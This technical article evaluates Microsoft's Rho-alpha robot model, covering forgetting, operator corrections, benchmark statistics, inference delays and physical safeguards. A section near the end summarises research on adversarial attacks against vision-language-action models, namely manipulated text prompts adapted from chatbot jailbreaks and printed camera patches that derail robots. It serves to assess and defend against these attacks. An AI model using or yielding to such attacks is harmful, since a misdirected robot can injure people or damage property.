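When a network learns a new task, the changes to its weights can damage skills it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Andrey Kolobov told TechTalks in January that it was a risk for Rho-alpha. While the model learns one task from feedback, he said, it may get worse at others the robot isn't practising, unless the developers take steps to prevent this.

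The remedy TechTalks described was to collect data and update the model at regular intervals. This helps only because the team can mix new corrections with examples of older tasks, so an update that damages an old skill also increases the training error. If the robot learned immediately from each correction alone, the training error would not reflect that damage.

FlowDAgger leaves the original weights unchanged, which protects performance on other tasks well but not completely. In the hammer test, average success on the five other tasks fell by only 8 points, but success on one of them, a pushing task, dropped from 96% to 56%. The weights for pushing were intact, but the latent policy, which had trained on the hammer task, was now choosing the noise for pushing as well.

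This kind of forgetting is easy to reverse. If a team switches off the latent policy and goes back to random noise, it has exactly the model it started with. It could also keep a separate latent policy for each task and load the right one for each command. A team that has finetuned the whole model can get the original back only if it saved the old weights, and restoring them removes the new skill.

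Besides corrections, FlowDAgger trains the latent policy on attempts in which the robot succeeded by itself, together with the noise it used. In Murray and colleagues' version, these attempts make up half of every training batch. Including them keeps the latent policy from changing movements that already work.

Amin and colleagues instead start each round of training from the original pretrained model, rather than the previous round's version, and train on all the data collected for the task so far. This keeps damage to earlier skills from accumulating over several rounds, but doesn't prevent it within a round. Bagaria and colleagues list the risk of such damage and the amount of computing needed as drawbacks of updating a whole model during use.

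Researchers disagree about how much a robot model forgets when all its weights are trained. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models forgot little when they were built with broad pretraining, a small set of added weights, and reward-driven learning from the model's own attempts. Removing any one of these made forgetting significantly worse. LoRA-DAgger had the first two but imitated corrections instead of learning from rewards, which may explain why it did so badly in the hammer test.

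*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) is more cautious and argues that existing tests make models look more resistant to forgetting than they are. Its own tests on physical robots had good results when training included stored examples of earlier tasks, a method much like the remedy TechTalks described. Murray and colleagues measured forgetting only in simulation, and nobody has measured it for Rho after corrections. A team should therefore retest its robot on its other tasks before relying on it for them.

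### Late, inconsistent and mistaken corrections

People who correct a robot often step in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek saw this when they collected corrections for simulated driving in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, or noticed a small error and waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a robot improves, because people trust it more.

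If the supervisor takes over just before a vehicle hits a tree, the vehicle learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on its path. In the same way, an operator who waits until a plug is jammed teaches the robot to free a jammed plug rather than to line it up properly in the first place. Late corrections are still useful, but they produced worse drivers than prompt corrections did. To address this, Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards how late each correction was, then train the model to avoid the situations that probably led to the correction.

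If the operator takes over partway through a chunk, Rho's version of FlowDAgger keeps the whole chunk, including the robot's movements just before the takeover. If the takeover comes after eight of 16 movements, half of what the latent policy learns to reproduce from that chunk may be the mistake the operator was reacting to. At 30 commands a second, a chunk lasts only about half a second, so the effect is probably minor unless takeovers are very frequent.

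Taking over too early wastes effort, because the operator demonstrates things the robot can already do. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot asks for help when the signals from its VLM to its action expert start to look unusual. The software then adjusts the timing after each takeover. The request came too late if the operator's first movement undoes what the robot just did, and too early if the robot would have made the same movement as the operator.

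Corrections can also contradict each other, as when one operator steers around a mug on the left and another on the right. The latent policy learns by regression, so it moves towards the average of the two starting noises. The frozen action expert offers some protection because it can turn many different noises into a clean path on one side or the other. But if the average falls near the boundary between noises that lead left and noises that lead right, the robot could go either way or hit the mug. Operators can reduce this risk by agreeing on one way of doing the task.

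Even a careful operator may not know what the robot was about to do, and might move the gripper to the right side of an object when the robot had learned a good grasp from the left. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 steps of corrections and rated them below ordinary demonstrations. The robot's final strategy also tended to differ from the one in the corrections, and scored at least as well.

Rho's software can't detect a bad correction. It discards a correction when it can't find noise that reproduces the movement, but this only checks whether the calculation worked. If an operator pushes a plug in crooked and the action expert can generate that movement, the software accepts the correction, and someone has to notice the mistake and delete the recording. RECAP could in principle use its value function to judge corrections, but Amin and colleagues label them all as positive. They acknowledge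 that this is reasonable only if experts always give good corrections.

Other methods allow for imperfect teachers. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections of humanoid robots will be a mixture of good and bad, because such robots are hard to steer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, have the robot estimate a range of possible outcomes for each action and favour actions whose bad outcomes are less severe. Both methods use reward-driven learning, so the robot can learn from more than the person's movements. FlowDAgger learns only from the corrections and the robot's own successful attempts.

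The takeover can spoil the data. If the operator's controls are in a different position from the robot, the arm or hand jumps when control changes, and the model may learn to copy the jump. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a fix for robots with many-jointed hands. The robot returns to an earlier position, the operator matches its pose, and the software blends the model's and the operator's hand commands over two seconds. A SpaceMouse largely avoids the problem because it moves the gripper from its current position. Anyone who corrects a UR AI Trainer with its leader arms would need to line them up with the follower arms before taking over.

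## Measuring how well the model works

Microsoft compared Rho with three other downloadable robot models: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and, in some tests, MolmoAct2. Rho had or tied for the highest average score in every comparison that Bagaria and colleagues published. How useful these results are for choosing a model depends on how the team ran the trials and what each model had learned beforehand.

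### Running a fair trial

Robot models are so sensitive to their surroundings that a careless test can reflect changes in the room rather than the model's ability. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding model that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganized, the same model failed all eight trials from the same starting positions.

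Starting positions matter just as much. Two of their shirt-folding models had similar success rates, 72% and 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If a tester had happened to use easy positions for one model and hard ones for the other, the first would have looked far better.

Bagaria and colleagues avoided this on all three of their robots by testing the models in rounds:

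1. An operator chooses a starting arrangement and sets up the robot and objects to match.
2. One model attempts the task without help.
3. The operator restores the arrangement and runs the next model, until each has had one trial.
4. The next round uses a new arrangement.

Every model is therefore tested on the same positions at about the same time of day. The cameras, controller settings and instructions stay the same throughout. The time limit was 30 seconds for the BusyBox and FR3 Duo tasks, 60 seconds for packing a toolbox and 90 seconds for tidying small electronics.

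A trial counts as a success only if everything is in place when the time is up, so a plug that goes in but falls out again is a failure. A trial also fails if the model's behaviour forces the operator to stop the robot. If a camera or network fault spoils a trial before the model has really started, the operator repeats it.

The team scored task progress separately. Packing the toolbox has four stages worth 25% each: lifting the tray, fitting it into the box, closing the lid and fastening the latch. Such scores can show partial success that a success rate misses. In a study by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one model served a pancake in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped it in all 23. However, the score depends on how the testers divide the task. Moving a plug has only two stages, so a robot that always picks up the plug but never inserts it scores 50%.

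Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the person running the trials shouldn't know which model is controlling the robot, and shouldn't have recorded the demonstrations. Someone who recorded them knows how to arrange the table so that the robot succeeds. Bagaria and colleagues do not mention hiding the models' identities. Andrey Kolobov, the project lead, recorded many of the YAM Box demonstrations and ran the final trials on that robot, and Michael Murray did both on the FR3 Duo. Strict rules for success limit bias, since a plug is either in the socket or not. But an operator who hopes that Rho will win could still unintentionally reset the table a little more carefully for it.

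### Can a robot use a rearranged BusyBox?

The BusyBox has five modules with different controls and a sixth with a display. The modules snap together in a three-by-two grid, and each can go in any position and face any of four directions. The same controls can therefore be arranged in well over a million ways. A person who has learned to use one arrangement can use any other straight away.

*Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* tested whether robot models can do this too. The researchers recorded 1,993 demonstrations on one standard arrangement, using a two-armed Mobile ALOHA robot. Before each demonstration, the operator set the controls and placed the box as a script specified. Several hundred demonstrations began in positions where earlier models had got stuck, which helped especially with pulling wires and turning the knob.

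The researchers finetuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, the predecessor of N1.7, on these demonstrations. They then gave both models the same 60 commands on each of three boxes. The first box had the standard arrangement, the second had its buttons, wires and display moved, and the third had every module with controls moved or turned. The researchers left out commands to insert wires because neither model consistently reached even 10% success at that task on the standard box.

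Both models did fairly well on the standard box and much worse on the other two. On the second box, they even got worse at using controls that had stayed in place, such as the switches. The researchers suspect that the new modules next to those controls caused this drop.

When a module had moved, π0.5 often froze. GR00T almost always reached for where the module sits on the standard box, which suggests that it had memorized positions and made too little use of the fixed camera. On the third box, where the wires module was in its usual place but upside down, GR00T failed every wire task, often because it pulled out a wire of the wrong colour.

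GR00T also failed some trials after completing the task. A trial was a success only if the right control was in the right position after 30 seconds and the robot had not changed any of the others. π0.5 normally stopped when it had finished, while GR00T often kept adjusting the controls and sometimes undid its own work.

*LoLA* (2025), which introduces another robot model, also uses six BusyBox tasks to compare models. For Rho, Bagaria and colleagues recorded a new set of about 2,000 demonstrations on the YAM Box. They varied the box's position and control settings, but they report no trials with rearranged modules. Rho's score therefore shows how well it can learn to use one box. Like GR00T, Rho receives the positions of its own grippers as input, so it could learn the same shortcut of reaching for a remembered place.

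### The results on physical robots

The table shows the share of trials each model completed.

| Test | Demonstrations | Trials per model | Rho | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusyBox, on the YAM Box | About 2,000 | 60 | 90% | 90% | Below 90% |
| Toolbox packing, on the UR AI Trainer | About 150 | 30 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Small-electronics cleanup, on the UR AI Trainer | About 160 | 30 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
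| Average of five tasks on the FR3 Duo | About 550 in total | 150 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |

The five FR3 Duo tasks are inserting a plug, stacking and unstacking tumblers, and putting test tubes into a rack and taking them out. Rho's largest leads over the better of its two rivals were in stacking tumblers (33.3 points) and racking test tubes (30 points), the tasks that need the most careful alignment. These were also hard for Rho, which succeeded in 70.0% and 63.3% of trials, compared with an average of about 89% on the other three tasks. Average task progress across all five was 88.7% for Rho, 71.3% for GR00T and 64.5% for π0.5, so Rho's rivals often completed part of a task even when they failed to finish it.

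On the BusyBox, Rho did no better than π0.5. Bagaria and colleagues note that these tasks are short, usually taking a practised operator less than 15 seconds, and that 2,000 demonstrations are enough to learn them well. Rho has an advantage when the task is long and demonstrations are few, the conditions its developers designed it for. A team that can record thousands of demonstrations of a simple task may have little reason to prefer Rho to π0.5.

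A model can also beat other models and still not be ready for work. Rho failed to pack the toolbox in more than half of its trials, and few factories could use a robot that fails that often without someone standing next to it.

### How certain is 14 out of 30?

Rho packed the toolbox in 14 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 6. Another 30 trials would probably give somewhat different numbers. To estimate how different, a tester can treat each trial as a toss of a weighted coin. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* trials, the standard error of its success rate is

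√(p(1 − p)/n)

For Rho, the standard error is √(0.467 × 0.533/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 29% to 65%. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples, is about 30% to 64% for Rho and 10% to 37% for π0.5.

Rho is probably better at this task, even though these intervals overlap. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about one time in 19. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 47 points, so Rho could be slightly better or far better.

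This calculation ignores the extra information that comes from matching the starting positions. Only rounds in which one model succeeds and the other fails from the same position help show which model is better.

The strength of the evidence for Rho depends on how often both models succeeded from the same starting position, which the published totals don't show. If Rho also succeeded from all six positions where π0.5 did, then it won all eight rounds in which only one model succeeded. A result this lopsided would happen about one time in 128 if the models were equally good. If the two models never succeeded from the same position, Rho won 14 such rounds and π0.5 won six. That is much weaker evidence, since a gap at least this large would happen about one time in nine between equally good models. Publishing the results by starting position would settle the question and take Microsoft almost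 no effort.

In the electronics task, Rho's 18 successes against π0.5's 12 are weak evidence that Rho is better, since a gap that large would appear about one time in five by chance. Rho's lead over GR00T is convincing both on that task, 18 to 4, and across the five FR3 Duo tasks, where Rho succeeded in 120 of 150 trials and GR00T in 75. The 95% interval for the FR3 Duo gap is about 20 to 40 percentage points.

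Rho and π0.5 tied on the BusyBox, with 54 successes in 60 trials. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 80% to 95%, and either model could be about ten points better than the other.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that papers should report counts as well as percentages. One of their pancake models succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. They calculated an 11% chance that the model with the lower score was the better one. With the same percentages over ten times as many trials, there would be hardly any doubt about which model was better.

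Microsoft would need about 380 trials to narrow Rho's toolbox interval to five percentage points either way. If each trial takes a minute and resetting the table takes another, that is nearly 13 hours of work per model. The result would still describe only one trained copy of each model. If Microsoft finetuned the models again on the same demonstrations, the scores could change by more than you would expect from the interval.

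### Is it the model or the midtraining?

Rho had an advantage on the UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo because Microsoft had already midtrained it on hundreds of hours of demonstrations from each robot, while π0.5 and GR00T started from general checkpoints. All three models then trained on the same demonstrations of the target task. The comparison is fair for someone choosing which model to download, who would get the midtrained version of Rho, but it doesn't show that Rho's design is better.

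Results on the plug task suggest that midtraining could explain much of Rho's lead. Rho beat its better rival on that task by 20 percentage points, or six successes in 30 trials. In Microsoft's separate test of midtraining on the same task, Rho had eight fewer successes without it. Both numbers are imprecise because there were so few trials, but Rho might not have led without midtraining.

The BusyBox results are also consistent with this explanation. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 and MolmoAct2 were both trained on robots similar to the YAM Box, and π0.5 tied with Rho. But MolmoAct2 scored lower than Rho even though Fang and colleagues had trained it on 720 hours of demonstrations from two-armed YAM robots, so experience with similar robots isn't enough by itself.

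Microsoft could separate the two effects by midtraining π0.5 on the same 280 hours of FR3 Duo demonstrations and repeating the five tasks. If Rho kept most of its 33-point lead, its design or earlier training would explain the lead. If the lead disappeared, Microsoft's most valuable assets would be its robot data and the idea of midtraining, both of which another team could apply to a different model.

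### RoboEval, a simulated test for two arms

Microsoft's simulated tests come closer to comparing the models themselves, because in them Rho started from Rho-base, without midtraining. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung et al., 2025) introduced one of these tests, along with more than 3,000 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. Bagaria and colleagues finetuned four models on the same demonstrations and ran each model 2,400 times, 300 times on each of the eight tasks.

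| Task | Rho | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube between arms | 80% | 79% | 86% | 64% |
| Lift a pot | 71% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Lift a tray | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Close a box | 50% | 53% | 28% | 44% |
| Pick up a book | 85% | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| Turn two valves | 69% | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 77% | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| Stack two blocks | 55% | 43% | 47% | 56% |
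| Average | 73.4% | 67% | 61% | 61% |

Rho's 6.3-point lead over π0.5 is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. All of it comes from four tasks: the two book tasks, the valve task and the block task. On the other four, Rho and π0.5 were within three points of each other. Bagaria and colleagues write that Rho matched the best rival on every task it didn't win, which slightly overstates its result on passing the cube, where MolmoAct2 led by six points.

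At each update, Rho and MolmoAct2 learned from eight mixtures of noise and demonstrated movement per training example, while π0.5 and GR00T learned from one, the default in their own software. The extra mixtures should make the training of Rho's action expert steadier, but nobody has measured how much of the 6.3 points they explain. They can't fully explain Rho's results, because MolmoAct2 also used eight and averaged only 61%. On the FR3 Duo, where Rho's lead was much larger, Microsoft's published settings use only one mixture per example for Rho.

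A more basic worry is that a developer may train rival models badly when comparing them with its own. The evidence here is reassuring, because Rho's rivals scored far higher in Microsoft's tests than in those of Wang and colleagues, who made the benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 averaged about 40% and GR00T N1.6 about 1%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues finetuned only part of GR00T and Microsoft used a newer version. The gap also shows how risky it is to compare scores from different papers, even for the same model on the same tasks.

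Wang and colleagues designed RoboEval to measure how a robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. In their tests, π0.5 and an older, smaller model called ACT succeeded about equally often at closing the box (54% and 48%). But π0.5's grippers travelled 2.7 times as far, and its movements were about four times as jerky. On a physical robot, this could cause more wear and more risk to anything nearby.

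Rho does well on these measures but is not far ahead. Its grippers travelled the shortest distance on average, 1.41 metres against 1.45 for π0.5. MolmoAct2 dropped or lost its grip on objects slightly less often than Rho and had the fewest collisions between its own arms, while π0.5 bumped into its surroundings least.

### LIBERO and the scripted expert

LIBERO's 40 one-armed tasks come in four groups of ten. They test how well a model works out where objects are, which object to pick and what goal to reach, and how well it handles tasks with several stages. Rho averaged 97.9% across 6,000 trials. Its rivals scored 97.2% (MolmoAct2), 96.9% (π0.5) and 96.5% (GR00T N1.7).

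Almost all of Rho's lead comes from the tasks with several stages, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Rho succeeded in 95.9% of these trials and MolmoAct2, the next best, in 93.2%.

After finetuning Rho on the official demonstrations, Bagaria and colleagues let it practise from the benchmark's training positions while an expert program written for LIBERO corrected it, and they trained the latent policy on those corrections. MolmoAct2's developers do not describe using such corrections for their model. The comparison is therefore between Rho trained on demonstrations and corrections and, at least in MolmoAct2's case, a model trained on demonstrations alone, so it is weak evidence of which model learns better from the same data.

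The rivals' scores also come from their developers' own reports, which may use different procedures. Fang and colleagues trained MolmoAct2 for 50,000 updates but reported the result from the best checkpoint, at 40,000. Choosing the best of several checkpoints tends to raise a score slightly, because their scores differ partly by luck. This flaw in the comparison favours MolmoAct2 rather than Rho.

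Elsewhere in their report, Bagaria and colleagues give Rho's LIBERO score as 98.3%, without mentioning corrections. If this is the score after ordinary finetuning, the corrections didn't help, and Rho would lead MolmoAct2 by 1.1 points without them. The 0.4-point difference between Rho's two scores is small enough to be chance. The 98.3% figure could also be a mistake, since it matches Rho's score on the group of tasks about where objects are. Microsoft could resolve this by publishing the scores before and after corrections.

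LIBERO is now too easy a test to distinguish the best models. Bagaria and colleagues say this is true of versions of Rho, and they rely more on RoboEval to choose between them.

Both simulated tests are also more forgiving than the physical trials in one respect. The simulator ends a trial as soon as the robot reaches the goal, so a model gets full credit for stacking blocks even if the robot would have knocked them over afterward.

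### Other wordings and other laboratories

Bagaria and colleagues have not systematically tested how Rho copes with different wordings, and the physical trials provide little evidence about it. The BusyBox commands follow fixed patterns, while a customer might say "press the green one" instead of "push the green button". On the other two robots, each model learned only one family of tasks, so it could often do well while almost ignoring the command.

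Any robot model is likely to struggle with unfamiliar wording because its demonstrations tend to come with repetitive instructions. Fang and colleagues mention one dataset with 39,350 demonstrations and only 104 different instructions. For MolmoAct2, they had a vision-language model rewrite the instructions in their robot data, which raised the number of distinct ones from 71,121 to 146,485. A simple first test for Rho would be to repeat the 60 BusyBox trials with each command worded several ways. The box and the demonstrations already exist, so the test would need only the operator's time.

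Bagaria and colleagues' claim that Rho performs best covers only models with downloadable weights, and they limit it to the models, training budgets and test procedures in their report. They say their experiments do not establish that Rho works well on all robots, in all environments or for all tasks. They tested midtraining on only three physical robots and caution that its benefits may depend on how varied and accurate the demonstrations are.

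As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published tests of Rho. The BusyBox comparison would be the easiest for outsiders to repeat, because Microsoft has released the demonstrations and the Rho weights, the plans for printing the box are public, and the rival models are free to download. A laboratory with a YAM Box could check the 90% score and then repeat the test with the modules rearranged. The toolbox and FR3 Duo comparisons, where Rho had its largest leads, are harder to check because Microsoft hasn't released the demonstrations it used for finetuning. Another group would have to record its own, and if its results differed, the cause could just as easily be the demonstrations as the model.

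## Running the model on a real robot safely

Rho can run on a computer on the robot, elsewhere in the building or in a distant data centre. A remote computer can be much more powerful, but the images and movement commands then have to cross a network. SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think on device* points out that the cloud isn't an option where connectivity is poor.

The robot needs commands at a steady rate while the model computes the next chunk of movements. A YAM Box or FR3 Duo takes one command every 33 milliseconds, and a UR AI Trainer takes one every 56. Most robot models need longer than that to produce a chunk.

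### On the robot, nearby or in the cloud

A nearby server is often faster than a computer on the robot, even counting network time. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found a shorter total delay with a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi than with Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a server with a high-end processor cut the delay to as little as a third of Thor's.

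Running the model on the robot avoids the network. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device works this way and takes 250 milliseconds from camera image to movement, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On Device*. The cloud version succeeds more often at tasks that need complex reasoning. As a compromise, *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes putting a very small model on the robot and calling the large one only occasionally.

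On 23 September 2026, Microsoft Research published *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, a blog post on moving AI models off the robot. According to its summary, this can improve task success and efficiency. The post shares authors with *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed and more cautious paper from March, and probably draws on the same measurements. *Offload or Overload* tested π0.5 rather than Rho, although Rho's project lead, Andrey Kolobov, co-wrote it.

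One test used π0.5, finetuned for two small arms that cost about $300 each. One arm had to pick up a roll of tape and hand it to the other, which had to put it in a box, all within 70 seconds. Each of three computers ran the task 20 times.

| Computer | Location | Time per chunk | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Cloud, with a fast connection | About 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor | On the robot | 144 ms | 80% |
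| Jetson AGX Orin | On the robot | 440 ms | 30% |

The Orin's low score is convincing because a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in 200. The robot ran out of planned movements before the next chunk was ready, so it moved in stops and starts. Most of its failures came while picking up the tape or handing it over, when an error of a few centimetres is enough to make the robot drop it.

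The evidence that small network delays matter is much weaker. With π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop-sized computer near the robot, success fell from 80% to 70% when the researchers added an average of 10 milliseconds of delay in each direction. If they again ran 20 trials under each condition, the robot succeeded 16 times without the added delay and 14 times with it. A gap at least that large would appear about seven times in ten even if the delay had no effect.

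Bagaria and colleagues do not give a prediction time for Rho, but π0.5's is probably a fair guide. Rho needs only about 2 billion of its vision-language parameters to generate movements, fewer than π0.5 uses, but its action expert is larger. A buyer should still time Rho on the computer that will run it before ordering that computer in quantity.

Bandwidth can also be a problem. Pohland and colleagues used about 100 megabits a second for one robot when they streamed video from three cameras with lossless compression, which preserves every pixel. Stronger compression, to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, discarded some detail and lowered the success rate. Rho may be able to avoid this trade-off because it shrinks every image before using it, and the robot could do that before sending. Three uncompressed images of 256 by 192 pixels come to about 3.5 megabits. On a YAM Box, Rho uses a new set only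 about 1.2 times a second, so the average would be a little over 4 megabits a second.

One server can also handle several robots. An A100 processed four π0.5 requests together in 158 milliseconds, not much longer than Thor took for one. Sharing the server with other software is riskier. When a program that maps the robot's surroundings ran on the same A100, π0.5's delay rose by 75% under one way of dividing the processor and by 230% under another.

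Rho's three robots are stationary, so battery life, a strong reason to move the model off a mobile robot, hardly matters for them. For a single robot, the best choice is probably a good computer next to the workbench with a wired connection to the robot. This avoids the cloud's unpredictable delays and the limits of a computer small enough to fit on the robot.

### How to keep moving during a delay

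Suppose Rho takes 200 milliseconds to turn a set of images into a chunk. A robot that takes 30 commands a second goes through 0.2 × 30 = 6 control steps in that time. The UR AI Trainer takes 18 commands a second, so it goes through 3.6. The real delay is slightly longer because the cameras also take time to deliver their images.

In the simplest approach, the robot executes 25 movements in 0.83 seconds, then waits without moving for 0.2 seconds, so it is idle about a fifth of the time. The pauses also make its motion unlike the demonstrations it learned from.

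The software can instead compute the next chunk while the robot is executing the current one. But the two chunks may follow different paths. If the old chunk takes the gripper over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them makes the arm jerk. Averaging them could send the gripper straight into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced a solution called real-time chunking. It treats the next chunk like a picture with a missing part that has to match the rest. Suppose a chunk has 30 movements and the software starts on the next one after the robot has executed 15. With a delay of six steps, the new chunk has three parts:

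- **Movements 1 to 6** are frozen. The robot will already have executed them from the old chunk by the time the new one is ready.
- **Movements 7 to 15** overlap with the end of the old chunk. The model can change them, but the software pulls them towards the old plan.
- **Movements 16 to 30** are new, and nothing in the old chunk constrains them.

The pull works through flow matching. At each step from noise to movement, the software estimates what the finished chunk will be, compares it with the old one and adjusts the velocity to reduce the difference. Frozen movements have a weight of 1 in this comparison. The weight of the overlapping ones is

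c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1)

where c falls evenly from 0.9 at movement 7 to 0.1 at movement 15. This gives movement 7 a weight of 0.76, movement 11 a weight of 0.19 and movement 15 less than 0.01. The robot therefore changes course gradually, and new images have more influence on later movements.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in network cables. They ran ten trials per task for each method and delay, totaling 28 hours. Real-time chunking worked as well with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay as without it. A robot that waited for each chunk got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly at the longer delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

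The method needs no retraining, but it raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a later version in which the model is trained to continue from the frozen movements.

Real-time chunking can't help once the old chunk runs out. Pohland and colleagues were using it when the Orin failed. In the example above, the robot needs six movements to get through the delay, so it has to start the next prediction after at most 24 of the 30. Rho's usual setting of 25 would leave only five.

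Bagaria and colleagues say that Rho can work with real-time chunking, but they report no tests of the combination. Rho's movement targets are relative to the gripper's pose at the start of each chunk, so the software would have to convert the rest of the old chunk to the new starting pose before freezing any of it. A mistake in that conversion could cause the kind of jerk that real-time chunking is meant to prevent.

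A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly. If someone reaches onto the table just after the cameras have taken their images, the robot in the example takes its next images half a second later and needs another 0.2 seconds to process them. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 70 centimetres in those 0.7 seconds. With the simpler method of waiting, the reaction could take about 1.2 seconds. Both methods are too slow for anyone to rely on the model to protect people.

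### What the safeguards cover

Microsoft's physical tests relied on safeguards outside the model. The robots' controllers enforced limits regardless of what Rho predicted, and an operator stayed within reach of the emergency stop. For robots that learn from corrections, Bagaria and colleagues also recommend human supervision, limits on the workspace and testing each updated model before use.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it misses |
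|---|---|---|
| Joint and reach limits | An arm bending too far or straining towards an impossible pose | A collision within the arm's normal range |
| Workspace limits | A gripper leaving the permitted area | A hand or a fragile object inside that area |
| Movement and gripper limits | Commands outside the allowed range | A permitted squeeze that crushes an egg |
| Communication watchdog | Continued motion after commands stop arriving | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
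| Operator at the emergency stop | Visible trouble that the software allows | Anything too quick or too subtle for the operator |
| Test before deployment | Common failures | Rare failures and untested situations |

A movement can stay within all the automatic limits and still make no sense. For example, a robot that should cut a piece of string could instead cut a power cable next to it, with every joint angle, position and gripper command within its limits. The operator might stop the robot in time, but otherwise the protection has to come from setting up the work with no cable there.

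On the UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo, the controllers also use impedance control, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring connected it to its target. If the spring's stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and an obstacle holds the gripper 2 centimetres short of its target, the arm pushes with 10 newtons. This softens many collisions, but the force keeps increasing if the model moves the target further into the obstacle.

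When the model runs on a remote server, one watchdog should monitor the commands to the arms and a second should monitor the network connection. If a computer on the robot stores a chunk and passes it to the arms one movement at a time, commands can keep arriving for most of a second after the network fails. A watchdog that monitors only those commands would not detect the failure during that time. Stopping also has to be safe, which it may not be if the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

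Tests before deployment are good at catching an update that has damaged an old skill, if they include the old tasks, but they are much worse at ruling out rare dangers. If an updated model does nothing dangerous in 30 trials, its true rate of dangerous behavior could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an incident, and the next update would require a new set of trials.

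The protections Bagaria and colleagues describe do not include a sensor that detects people, such as a light curtain or laser scanner. That is reasonable in a laboratory where someone watches every trial. A factory that left the robot unattended would need a fence or such a sensor, wired to stop the arms without involving Rho.

### Misunderstood and harmful commands

The best evidence on how robot models respond to different wordings comes from models other than Rho. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark, found that rewording commands made little difference. Further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the commands altogether, because they had learned which task went with which scene.

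*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported similar results. Models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark failed completely after changes to the objects, positions and instructions. Some kept reaching for an object after the researchers had replaced it with something irrelevant, and made the same movements when the command was gibberish.

Testing only reworded commands can be misleading, because a robot that pushes the green button for both "push the green button" and "press the green one" may understand both commands or neither. The team also has to ask for the red button with everything else unchanged, and then for a button that doesn't exist. If the robot pushes something when asked for the nonexistent button, it is unsafe to use with open-ended commands.

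A chatbot can refuse a harmful command in words, but Rho outputs only movements when it controls a robot. The Phi model it derives from was trained on some safety data, but nobody has shown that this makes Rho less likely to carry out harmful commands.

Attackers can also misdirect a VLA with text that doesn't mention anything harmful, so a filter for dangerous words would be weak protection. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues adapted methods for getting around chatbots' safeguards. They found that manipulated text at the start of a task could make common VLAs produce almost any movement, and the effect often lasted.

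Attackers can also manipulate a robot through its camera images. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, first released in 2024, showed that a small printed pattern in view of the camera could reduce a model's success rate to zero in some cases. These attacks usually rely on detailed knowledge of the model, which anyone can get if the model's weights are downloadable, as Rho's are.

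For most companies, avoiding free-form commands is the practical choice. If a robot has eight jobs, its software can offer eight buttons, each linked to wording the team has tested. This loses much of the appeal of a language-controlled robot, but it removes most of the risk from misunderstood or manipulated text. The buttons don't protect against altered scenes, so the company still has to control what people can put on the robot's table.

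### Letting a general model plan

A company that wants open-ended commands could put a general model between the person and the robot. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could take the request "get this box ready for testing", examine a camera image, choose a first step and send Rho a short command in familiar wording, such as "Flip the top switch on". It could then check a new image before choosing the next step. It could also refuse a dangerous request, which Rho can't do.

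Bagaria and colleagues cite recent results in which GPT-6 Astra significantly improved VLAs' performance by supervising them in this way. They have not tested this approach with Rho and list it as future work.

Checking and retrying could be as valuable as planning. If a job has five steps and Rho succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the job only 59% of the time. If the planner detects every failure and each step gets one more try with the same 90% chance of success, this rises to 95%. The real gain would be smaller, because some failures can't be undone and a robot that fails once from a given position is likely to fail there again.

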